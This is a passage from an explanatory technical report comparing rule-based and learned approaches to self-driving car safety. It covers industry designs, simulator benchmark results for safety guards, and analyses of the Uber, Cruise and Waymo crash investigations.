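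NVIDIA runs a classical safety stack in parallel with its end-to-end system to provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, according to Kani's early 2026 article *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. An undated NVIDIA product page calls the classical stack's perception and planning "safety-certified" and places Alpamayo in the end-to-end stack. The Alpamayo family had grown from 10 billion to 32 billion parameters by mid-2026, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo 2 Super AI model for safer robotaxis*.

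In June 2026, NVIDIA described the guardrails in its Halos safety system as "deterministic, rule-based functions". This is the clearest commitment to explicit rules from any company with an end-to-end driver. However, a deterministic function always gives the same response to the same input, even if that input is wrong. The same layer of Halos includes "world model perception". In the announcement, NVIDIA does not explain how much of that perception is learned, give the formulas for the rules, or specify which stack prevails in a disagreement.

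Mobileye has kept an explicit scene state and RSS. Its *Compound AI* (2025) combines end-to-end learning with purpose-built algorithms, and describes RSS as covering safety principles that "don't need to be learned". Because Mobileye uses redundant sensing, the rules can be applied to more than one scene state. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz accept that any scene state leaves something out, and suggest adding a subsystem that bypasses the scene state.

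**Wayve**, a London company that licenses its driving software to carmakers, is much less specific. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (July 2026) reports that Wayve's end-to-end engine produces a "safety map" of the traffic and identifies safe paths. The map could be an extra output of the driving network, but Wayve has not explained how it checks a path. In December 2025, Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in a Wayve diagram but could find no details of what it does. Wayve has therefore not disclosed whether any hard rules remain. Eiichi Akashi, the technology chief of Wayve's customer Nissan, calls the system the "most advanced" but finds it hard to see how it makes decisions.

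**Tesla** also does not disclose whether any explicit check remains between its network and the controls. The speaker profile for Elluswamy's June talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), describes FSD as an end-to-end network that uses only cameras. Tesla's cars display surrounding vehicles and lanes to the driver, so the system evidently produces a scene state. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suspect that this state comes from a second head. The display does not show whether any rule uses it.

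Several of these products rely on a person as the last check. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved FSD Supervised as a driver assistance system, with the driver responsible at all times. IoT Insider reported that when Wayve began offering rides through Uber in London in 2026, a licensed driver stayed in the car to supervise. A driverless taxi has no driver to make that check, and Elluswamy said in early 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were running without a safety driver.

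### The case for rules first

Mobileye argues against using data to learn what can be calculated. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz compare a driving system with ChatGPT, which writes a short program to multiply two large numbers instead of relying on what it learned from text. Stopping distance can likewise be calculated with a formula. An explicit formula is also easier to inspect and adjust than a network that imitates people, many of whom drive badly.

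They also think an explicit scene state reduces the amount of data needed. It limits what the system can represent, but it gives each part a smaller task to learn. An end-to-end model avoids that limit but needs far more examples. In another article, Mobileye concludes that an end-to-end approach is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for self-driving.

### The case for learning without hand-written rules

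Wayve's engineers argue that rules fail where safety is hardest to ensure, because nobody can write rules for unforeseen situations. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, told Reuters that the logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" in those situations, whereas human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious when they don't know what will happen next. A network trained on enough driving might learn to do the same.

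Elluswamy says Tesla found some driving judgements hard to put into code, such as briefly entering an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, or slowing down because an animal looks as if it is about to cross. Tesla considers human driving a better source for these judgements. Tesla and Wayve both expect that simple models with more data will eventually beat carefully engineered ones, as has often happened elsewhere in AI. Wayve reports testing its system in hundreds of cities without mapping them first.

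### The case for the mixture

Waymo, General Motors and NVIDIA want a learned driver with enough structure around it that it can be checked. Agarwal argues that modular systems need little data and are easy to validate but adapt poorly to new places, while pure end-to-end systems have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In GM's design, the planner receives learned internal values and a readable list of objects. The list also goes to guardrails that check physical limits, drivable space and safety margins. The readable outputs raise the minimum standard of driving without limiting what the planner can learn from the learned values.

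Validation is another reason to divide the system into parts. Understanding AI points out that a company has to show that its car is safe as well as make it safe. When each part has a known job, engineers can test whether the perception network found every object it should have. Dolgov says a single network may be an easy way to start but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

### Where the positions differ on facts

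To estimate how quickly more data removes rare failures, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine a system that fails once in a million hours. Its failures come from 1,000 rare situations, each of which occurs once in a billion hours. To reach one failure in ten million hours, the developer has to fix 900 of them. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, encounters about one of these situations a day, so they estimate that the work would take around three years.

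That is too optimistic on their own assumptions, because as the developer fixes some situations, the remaining ones turn up less often. Allowing for this, the work would take more than six years. But it would take about 17 months if FSD were driving for all of the 4.4 million hours a day that Elluswamy claims for Tesla's fleet, and it could be faster if one fix also covered similar situations. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that no one knows the distribution of rare situations.

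Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, add a mathematical argument. Ordinary scenes often allow several good actions, but a recording shows only the one that the driver chose. These arbitrary choices add noise to the training. After *T* training steps, the useful signal about a situation with probability *p* is proportional to *pT*, and the noise is proportional to √(*T*/*d*), where *d* is the number of values in the input. Their ratio is:

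signal / noise ≈ *p*√(*Td*)

The network learns the situation only once this ratio is large enough, which takes about 1/(*dp*²) steps. A situation ten times rarer therefore needs 100 times as much data. When all the rare situations are added up, cutting the total error a hundredfold takes 100 million times as much data if rare situations are moderately common, and 10²⁰ times as much if they make up a larger share of driving.

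The argument is a good reason to train perception on labels, since a label such as "car, 40 metres ahead" usually has one right answer and so adds much less noise. But it is too pessimistic as a forecast for end-to-end driving, because it analyses a small network in which the right answers for different rare situations can be unrelated, so learning one need not help with another. On a real road, learning to avoid a sofa also helps a network avoid a mattress. Developers also collect or simulate extra examples of rare situations. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes how Mobileye does this too, with a tool called Meteor that searches for failures. The paper does not claim that end-to-end learning cannot work.

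Whether rules help or hinder in unusual situations probably depends on the rule. A strict ban on crossing the centre line would stop Elluswamy's car from avoiding the puddle. A following-distance rule would still allow this, and it is hard to think of an unforeseen situation in which driving too close to a stationary lorry is safer. Wayve's objection is therefore much stronger against rules about traffic law than against rules about physical distance. Even a distance rule does harm if it makes the car brake for obstacles that aren't there, so a guard should be judged by how many crashes it prevents and how many it causes.

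The mixture depends more than the other two positions do on how often the driver and its checker fail together. Waymo and GM value readable outputs partly because engineers can test them, but their planners also use learned internal values that nobody can read. The plan may therefore fail to account for an object even when the list of objects is correct. When the list is wrong, the plan may be wrong for the same reason. An engineer could measure this by recording every dangerous plan and counting how often the checker's scene state lacked the object that the plan missed. None of the five companies' design descriptions gives this figure.

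## Measuring what rules add in simulation

On a real road, it is hard to tell whether a crash came from bad perception or bad planning. In a simulator, researchers can give a planner the true state in place of perception's output and see what changes. They call a driving program that reads the true state a privileged agent.

### Rules that read the true state

The nuPlan simulator tests planners in this way, on 15-second scenes built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. The planner receives a detailed map and the position, heading and speed of every road user, with no missed objects. Scores run from 0 to 100 and reward progress, comfort and keeping clear of others. If the car causes a collision, its score for that scene usually drops to zero.

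*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* calls the rule-based version of its PDM planner PDM-Closed. It repeats these steps as it drives:

1. It finds the lanes that lead along the route and takes their centre line as its path.
2. It forecasts where every other road user will be, assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction.
3. It applies the IDM car-following formula with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and three sideways positions: on the centre line and a metre to either side. This gives 15 candidate trajectories.
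4. It simulates four seconds of each candidate, including the errors the controller would make in following it.
5. It scores the candidates for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best.
6. If even the best candidate would collide within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop.

PDM-Closed scored 92 when other road users reacted to the car and 93 when they repeated their recorded movements. The plain IDM formula scored 77 and 76, and the best learned planner scored 72 and 73. A hybrid version of PDM-Closed ranked first among 25 teams in the 2023 nuPlan challenge. It added a network that adjusted the part of the planned path more than two seconds ahead, because part of the contest rewarded accurate long forecasts. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the hybrid drove the same way as PDM-Closed. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents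 the benchmark, describes the planner with the best closed-loop score as "mostly rule-based".

These scores are high partly because the function that ranks the 15 candidates closely resembles nuPlan's own scoring. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested PDM-Closed in rarer situations, and its score fell from 92 to 42, still the best of any planner tested. It got past a parked car in only the easiest of ten overtaking scenes, the one without oncoming traffic, and it handled jaywalkers worse than plain IDM. PDM-Closed had the true state throughout, so perception errors did not cause the drop.

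### PDM-Lite and its extra knowledge

PDM-Lite brings the same approach to CARLA, which also simulates camera, lidar and radar data, so that privileged agents and sensor-based ones can drive the same routes. According to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024), PDM-Lite takes a proposed speed from IDM, forecasts the motion of all vehicles two seconds ahead, and sets the target speed to zero if its own car would overlap with another.

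CARLA's main measure is the driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. The success rate is stricter, counting only routes completed without a penalised infraction. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes with one hazard each, PDM-Lite had a driving score of 97.0 and a success rate of 92.3%. The best sensor-based model in the comparison, TransFuser++, had a driving score of 84.2 and a success rate of 67.3%.

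PDM-Lite scores higher than any car could with perfect sensors, because it has access to more than the true state. *CaRL* (2025) notes that PDM-Lite extracts information about the test scenarios that no existing perception system predicts. When an obstacle is going to appear, it shifts its path towards the next lane, and it slows for a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a parked car but will step out. According to *DriveLM* (2023), its results vary with the random traffic but not with the weather.

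This foresight causes trouble when PDM-Lite is used as a teacher, because the network learns from recordings in which the car brakes for no visible reason. Zimmerlin and colleagues adjusted PDM-Lite to brake later, when the pedestrian was in view. Networks trained on the new recordings hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, while PDM-Lite's own collision rate stayed the same. *LEAD* (2025) narrowed more of these gaps between teacher and student, and the resulting sensor-based model, TransFuser v6, reached a driving score of 95 on Bench2Drive.

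### Familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same road

A high Bench2Drive score can reflect memorization, since models usually train on the same kinds of scenario that the benchmark tests. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) checks for this with 100 pairs of CARLA routes, which average about 219 metres in length. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and task, but one uses standard CARLA objects and the other changes one thing. For example, an animal crosses where a pedestrian would, a construction site has no warning sign, or a wall printed with a photograph of a road blocks the way. The benchmark includes 17 kinds of change and prohibits training on any of them. The difference in a model's results between the two routes shows how much its success depends on familiar details.

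The next table gives the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, which stays close to the lower of the two. The figures for BridgeDrive and TransFuser v6 come from Fail2Drive's public leaderboard, as reported in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026).

| Agent | Input | Planner | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes |
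|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite, extended | True state | Explicit rules | 96.3 | 94.6 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True state | Learned | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| BridgeDrive | Sensors | Learned | about 93 | 78.3 |
| TransFuser v6 | Sensors | Learned | 91.7 | 74.8 |
| TransFuser++ | Sensors | Learned | 80.8 | 67.5 |

PlanT 2.0, a learned planner, scored lower on unfamiliar routes than all three sensor-based models in the table, even though it had the exact position of every obstacle. Perception errors therefore do not explain the whole gap between learned models and PDM-Lite.

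*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) had already shown that the planner learns to change lanes when cones are present, instead of learning distances. When the researchers moved a construction site to the opposite lane, PlanT still planned to swerve around it. When they put the site back in PlanT's own lane and removed the cones, leaving only the large warning sign, PlanT planned to drive straight on. The researchers attribute this to the training data, because CARLA offers few kinds of obstacle and PDM-Lite, the teacher, always avoids them in the same way. On the Fail2Drive routes, removing the cones cut PlanT's score from 100 to zero. A distance rule would not make this mistake, because it uses an obstacle's position and ignores its appearance.

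Gerstenecker and colleagues extended PDM-Lite to handle the new scenarios, partly to check that each one had a solution. Its score of 94.6 therefore shows that rules can solve these situations once someone has seen them and written the code. PDM-Closed's fall from 92 to 42 is better evidence of how a rule-based planner performs in situations its programmers did not prepare for.

Two failures of TransFuser++ show how a guard depends on the network's detections. On one blocked road, the network detected the vehicle in its way but planned to continue at full speed. A guard that used the network's detections would have stopped the car. On another route, a large obstacle was clearly visible in the lidar data, but the network did not report it, so the same guard would not have reacted.

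### A guard on the final command

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built such a guard in 2026 and attached it to TransFuser v6 without retraining the network. The network's command consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one that runs from full braking to full throttle. Before the command reaches the car, the guard reads four signals:

- the objects that the network has detected, with their type and the network's confidence
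- the network's map of the surroundings as seen from above
- radar returns, which give distance and speed but not type
- the path that the network plans to follow

Five rules use these signals to limit the command:

1. Do not drive into an obstacle on the planned path.
2. Keep to the urban speed limit.
3. Stop for a red light.
4. Give way to a pedestrian who is in front of the car or about to step there.
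5. Steer less sharply at higher speeds, so that the tyres keep their grip.

The first rule prevents the most collisions. It considers only obstacles within a corridor around the planned path, so parked cars at the kerb do not trigger it. If the path bends around an obstacle, the corridor narrows to let the car pass. The rule checks for obstacles twice, once using the network's detections with speeds from the radar and once using the radar alone, and acts on the more cautious result. The radar-only check can detect an object that the network has no category for. If a confirmed obstacle briefly disappears from view, the guard keeps it in memory for a short time.

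The required gap comes from a version of the RSS formula that omits acceleration during the response time, which makes the gap about four metres shorter in the running example. The guard partly compensates by blocking the throttle whenever an obstacle on the path is not clearly pulling away.

The red-light rule shows how a distance becomes a limit on the command. If the stop line is *d* metres away and the car can brake at *a*, the highest speed from which it can stop is √(2*ad*). The limit is:

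highest allowed command = (√(2*ad*) − current speed) / *v*₀

The constant *v*₀ converts a speed into a command, and the guard keeps the result between −1 and 1. Suppose *a* is 6 metres per second squared, *v*₀ is 5 metres per second, the car is travelling at 14 metres per second and the network outputs a throttle of 0.3. With 25 metres to go, the limit is 0.66, so the guard changes nothing. With 12 metres to go, the limit is −0.4, so the guard replaces the throttle with 40% braking.

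The last step is a projection, which finds the allowed command closest to the network's command. Each rule limits only steering or only speed, so the projection adjusts each to its nearest allowed value. If several rules limit the same value, the strictest one applies. An engineer can trace every correction to the rule that caused it.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe these corrections as safe by construction, provided that perception reports the hazard correctly. Even then, this guarantee is weaker than the RSS proof, because the red-light formula requires braking only once the car is already going too fast to stop before the line at the assumed braking rate. The guard therefore relies on a cautious assumed rate and some spare distance before the line.

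### What the guard gained and what it cost

The researchers ran the guarded model three times on each Fail2Drive route.

| Measure | Familiar, without guard | Familiar, with guard | Unfamiliar, without guard | Unfamiliar, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Harmonic mean | 91.7 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 80.6 |

The guard made the largest difference on unfamiliar routes, where the success rate rose by more than ten percentage points. Runs with a pedestrian collision fell from 19 of 300 (6.3%) to 9 (3.0%), those with a fixed-object collision from 45 (15.0%) to 23 (7.7%), and those with a vehicle collision from 14 (4.7%) to 10 (3.3%). The drop for fixed objects is the most convincing, while the drop for vehicles could easily be due to chance.

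But the guard also increased infractions for driving too slowly from 72.3% of routes to 92.0%, and the car ran out of time on 5 to 8 percentage points more routes. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues show a case in which the network planned a path into the oncoming lane. The guard stopped the car but could only limit commands, not generate a better path, so the car sat there until time ran out.

On familiar routes, the guard mostly hindered driving. It also lowered TransFuser v6's success rate on Bench2Drive from 99.0% to 94.8%. The model had almost no failures for the guard to prevent, so nearly every intervention that changed a route's outcome turned a success into a failure. The same rules would appear much more useful with a model that fails more often.

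The researchers ran the guarded model themselves but took the unguarded scores from the public leaderboard, which weakens the comparison. They used the same network weights and test protocol and attribute every difference to the guard, but CARLA results vary from run to run. Zimmerlin and colleagues saw identical agents differ by more than one point of driving score when they resubmitted them to CARLA's official leaderboard. Such variation could explain the 0.5-point gain in driving score, but probably not the rise in success rate.

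Whether the guard helped on unfamiliar routes depends on the measure. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that the driving score is at fault because it treats a stalled car much like a crash. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that the score can also reward stopping early. On routes averaging more than 12 kilometres, they raised a model's driving score from 0.96 to 5.10 by making it stop for good after 1.5 kilometres, before it could collect more penalties. The success rate is biased too, as it evidently ignores slow driving, since 81.3% of the guarded runs succeeded although the car was too slow on 92.0% of routes. Because unnecessary braking carries its own risk, an engineer should look at collisions and delays separately.

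### Taking over from the driver

*Argus* can do what the guard cannot and drive around an obstacle. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, let a rule-based driver replace the end-to-end model for as long as a hazard lasts. Their system has three parts:

- The monitor builds a scene state from camera images with a separate network, BEVFormer. It forecasts the car and everyone around it for three seconds and checks for collisions, missed stop signals and a car that is stuck. It enlarges the forecast outlines of other vehicles to as much as twice their size, as a margin for error.
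- The gate hands over control when most of the last five checks have found a collision or a missed signal, or when the car has been stuck for long enough. It hands control back after 20 checks in a row without a hazard.
- The rule-based driver searches for a path around fixed obstacles and sets its speed with IDM. It treats pedestrians, red lights and anything else it might hit as if they were vehicles ahead.

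In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues tested Argus with BEVFormer's scene state and with the true state. Comparing the two separates the effect of the rules from the effect of perception. The table gives the success rates on Bench2Drive.

| End-to-end model | Alone | With Argus and camera perception | With Argus and the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% |
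| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% |

With camera perception, Argus achieved between 67% and 80% of the improvement it achieved with the true state. Perception errors accounted for the difference. The shortfall was greatest in overtaking, where the car has to judge a gap in other traffic. On overtaking routes, Argus improved neither TCP nor VAD with camera perception, but with the true state it raised VAD's success rate from 20% to 44%.

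Even with the true state, about half or more of the routes still failed, and UniAD with Argus had 3.9 collisions per kilometre. Wang and colleagues give a formal argument that their system keeps the car safe "given accurate perception and dynamics". Perception was accurate in these runs, but the dynamics were not, because the monitor has to estimate how other vehicles will move. The argument also covers only collisions with something ahead of the car, not a vehicle driving into its side.

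Takeovers were frequent, and with camera perception about 36% of them were unnecessary. That matters little for UniAD, which fails on 86% of routes without help. For TransFuser v6, takeovers with the same rate of false alarms could do more harm than good. Argus did, however, reduce stalling on Bench2Drive by 75% on average, while the guard on TransFuser v6 made delays more common. The two studies used very different drivers, but the ability to plan a way around an obstacle probably explains part of the difference. In a small test on ten routes, Wang and colleagues found that adding the path search to IDM eliminated stalling.

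### Building safety into the model

Other researchers put the safety checks inside the driving model, where they influence which path it chooses. They mostly test on NAVSIM, which uses real camera and lidar recordings. The model plans four seconds of driving from a single moment, and the benchmark calculates whether that plan would have caused a collision or left the road. It doesn't test how the model would drive in the situations its plan leads to.

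*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) builds on DiffusionDrive, a model that generates several possible paths. It adds penalties during training for leaving the road, getting too close to other road users and moving jerkily. While the car drives, it makes small variations of the model's preferred path, changing the speed and heading by 5% or shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It scores these variations and the model's second and third choices against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, then picks the safest.

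DiffusionDrive scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes, and DriveSafer in 340. A zero means that the car caused a collision, left the road or drove in a clearly wrong direction. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer road departures, which fell from 448 to 154. Other failures fell by only 9%, from 205 to 186. The road edges come from a stored map, and Sural and Rajkumar assume that the car knows its position on that map to within a lane. Avoiding collisions depends on learned perception and prediction, and it improved only slightly.

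*SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used a learned check and did better on collisions. For each of 128 candidate paths, the model predicts how other road users would move in response, then estimates the probability of avoiding each of them at half-second intervals. It multiplies these probabilities into one score and combines that with scores for staying on the road, progress and comfort. SafeDrive caused collisions in 61 of the 12,146 scenes, or 0.5%. DiffusionDrive's published score implies a rate of about 1.8%.

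SafeDrive's closed-loop results were much less impressive. It successfully completed 42.4% of Bench2Drive's routes, with a driving score of 66.8. These results are close to those of UniAD with Argus (39.6% and 68.6) and far below those of TransFuser v6. A plan that is safe for four seconds can still leave the car in a position where the next plan fails, and NAVSIM does not test for this.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are "proxy measures" and not formal guarantees. DriveSafer offers no formal guarantee either. If perception misses a pedestrian, SafeDrive's product of probabilities omits that pedestrian. The guard and Argus share this weakness but have the advantage that an engineer can read and change their rules.

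### What the simulated sensors leave out

Each of these benchmarks leaves out part of the problem. nuPlan has realistic traffic but no sensors. NAVSIM has real sensor data, but the car's actions do not change what it sees next. In CARLA they do, but the images are only roughly realistic. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore claim only that a model that fails on unfamiliar scenes in CARLA is not ready for the road, and caution that one that succeeds there may still not be ready.

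The result for the guard's radar channel most needs testing on real hardware, because this channel stops the car for objects that the network doesn't recognise. Real radar can miss many road users, as the nuScenes recordings showed, and it reacts to irrelevant metal objects. More misses would bring back some of the collisions that the guard prevented, and more false returns would make the car even slower. Researchers could partly test this by rerunning the same routes with faults from Possenti and colleagues' toolkit, such as a misaligned sensor.

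Simulation can also hide delays. Argus's monitor takes 365 milliseconds to process a frame when it uses camera perception and 4 milliseconds when it uses the true state. UniAD itself takes 535 milliseconds. A simulated frame lasts only 50 milliseconds, so the simulator evidently pauses until the software finishes. A real car travelling at 25 metres per second would cover about 9 metres while the monitor processed one frame, and the gate waits for several checks before it acts.

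Argus's rule-based driver also uses a comfortable braking rate of 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a good road car can achieve. When the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, its target gap is 22 metres. A real car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. Using these rules on a road car would require new values, which would make the car brake earlier and more often.

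At least one of these differences may understate what the rules add. BEVFormer is a research network that uses only cameras, and a robotaxi company's perception system is presumably far better. Perception errors could therefore remove a much smaller share of Argus's benefit in a commercial car. Nobody has published the equivalent comparison for the guard on TransFuser v6. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues chose not to measure perception quality, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap between the guarded model's 80.6 and PDM-Lite's 94.6 would close if the five rules used the true state.

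The tests are also short. The 300 guarded runs on unfamiliar routes total about 66 kilometres, and the car hit a pedestrian in nine runs. Gerstenecker and colleagues designed each of these routes to contain a hazard. To estimate a collision rate for ordinary driving from these results, an engineer would need to know how often such hazards occur on real roads.

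## Using the rules to explain a crash

After a crash, investigators want to know what failed. A conditional guarantee gives them a list of candidates, because it holds only if the scene state is accurate enough, other road users stay within the assumed limits, the car carries out the proper response, and a rule exists for the situation.

An investigator can often tell whether the failure was in perception, the rule, or the execution of its command by running the rule twice, since an explicit formula always gives the same result for the same inputs. The first run uses the scene state that the car recorded, and the second uses the true state, reconstructed from raw sensor recordings. If only the second run calls for braking in time, perception was at fault. If neither does, the problem is in the rule or its assumptions. If both do and the car still crashed, the failure occurred between the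 braking command and the brakes.

The four cases below come from official investigations and recall filings. The cars ran their makers' own software, so the calculations apply the RSS formula after the fact, using the earlier sample values (a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and guaranteed braking of 4 m/s²).

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, published a timeline of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was still more than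 100 metres away.

The software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It treated her as stationary or, once a label had lasted for a moment, as travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

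The distances in the table are calculated from the speeds the NTSB lists. In the last column, the pedestrian counts as an obstacle in the car's lane from the start, because she was walking towards it.

| Time before impact | Distance left | Scene state | Rule applied to the scene state | Rule applied to her true path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 108 m | Vehicle, not in the car's path | No limit | Safe, with 50 m to spare |
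| 3.9 s | 74 m | Vehicle moving along the next lane | No limit | Safe, with 15 m to spare |
| 2.6 s | 49 m | Stationary bicycle, not in the path | No limit | Brake, 10 m too short |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | Stationary unknown object, partly in the path | Brake, 29 m too short | Brake, 29 m too short |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle in the path | Brake, 33 m too short | Brake, 33 m too short |

Given her true path, the rule would have triggered about 3.1 seconds before the impact, and comfortable braking would have stopped the car. This result depends on an assumption about pedestrians as well as on perception. Under the assumption that someone walking towards the lane will stop at its edge, the rule would have triggered only when she crossed that edge. By then, the car could barely have stopped even with maximum braking.

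By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had recognised that a collision was imminent, so perception does not explain what happened after that. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or applying the brakes very abruptly. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within those limits after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually. The car hit the woman at about 17 metres per second. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 8 metres per second.

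So two premises failed, the accuracy of the scene state and the execution of the response. The NTSB instead identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

Uber's system also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded with ideal sensors, which is close to running a rule on the true state. The simulated system braked 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations in how the woman walked, because the slower car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h.

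Uber changed both parts. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber also left Volvo's system switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Uber had introduced the one-second delay to avoid braking for objects that weren't there. It reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, though by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

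### A bus that had stopped moving forward

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would take the rear section with it, so the car braked too late.

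This is the case where a distance rule would probably have helped most. The RSS formula needs only the current gap and speed, so if perception measured the visible rear section correctly, the wrong forecast would not have mattered.

The rule would have required too short a gap if the software had also given the whole bus the speed it assumed for the hidden front. For example, if the car had been travelling at 10 metres per second behind a bus that had slowed to 3, but the scene state listed the bus at 8, the rule would have required a gap of 13.1 metres instead of 16.6. The filing gives no speeds or distances, and does not specify whether the software had the bus's current speed wrong or only its forecast of the bus's movement.

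Cruise updated the software in all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash. The filing states that the same situation would not cause another collision but does not describe what changed in the code.

### A person under the car

In the second Cruise case, on 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

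The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car was travelling at 8.2 metres per second. At that speed the RSS formula requires about 12 metres for a stationary obstacle, so a rule using accurate information about the scene would have required immediate braking. Comfortable braking would not have been enough, but the engineers who investigated found that hard braking at that moment would still have avoided contact. The software had been losing and regaining track of her since the first collision. It detected that something occupied the road, but did not send the command to brake and steer until half a second after she entered the lane.

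The car ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h until a spinning wheel triggered a separate fault response. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), whether the software pulled the car over or kept it in place depended partly on the type of collision. It had classified this one as a side impact, after which it was designed to pull over.

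Under RSS, a car that has stopped with too short a gap must remain stopped, and the gap to a person under the car is zero. The rule would have kept the car still given the true state, but the scene state contained no person there, so the rule would have let the car move. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them.

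A few seconds earlier, when the woman first crossed in front of the Cruise car, the car correctly detected her but still accelerated from 2.5 to 6 metres per second because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to reduce speed for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A written rule requiring the same would have slowed the car using what it had already perceived.

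Cruise updated its collision detection and reported that the new version would have kept the car where it was. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, later closed its investigation, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

### A school bus and two conflicting priorities

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove past them before the lights went off. No one was hit, but the cars received 12 citations. A distance rule would not have prevented this, whether it used the scene state or the true state, because the lane beside the bus was clear. The danger was that a child might step out, and traffic law addresses that risk by requiring cars to wait.

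Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a conflict between two design aims, waiting for a school bus and keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Both aims had been in place for some time when an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the update, the software began to classify the waiting car as blocking the bus, and it resolved the conflict by driving on.

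The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo changed the ranking so that keeping out of the way no longer took precedence over waiting. This kind of ordering is explicit in rulebooks. Changing the ranking is also a more robust repair than correcting the prediction alone, because a wrong prediction about the bus should no longer make the car leave.

Even so, the violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In November, NHTSA began to examine whether the repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)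 reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the repair.

### What a rule log records

The Tempe table, apart from its last column, roughly resembles the log of a distance rule. For every check, such a log can record the rule, the object, the gap and speeds used, the required gap, the margin, and the command before and after the check. The guard on TransFuser v6 makes this possible for an end-to-end model, because an engineer can trace each of the guard's corrections to one rule.

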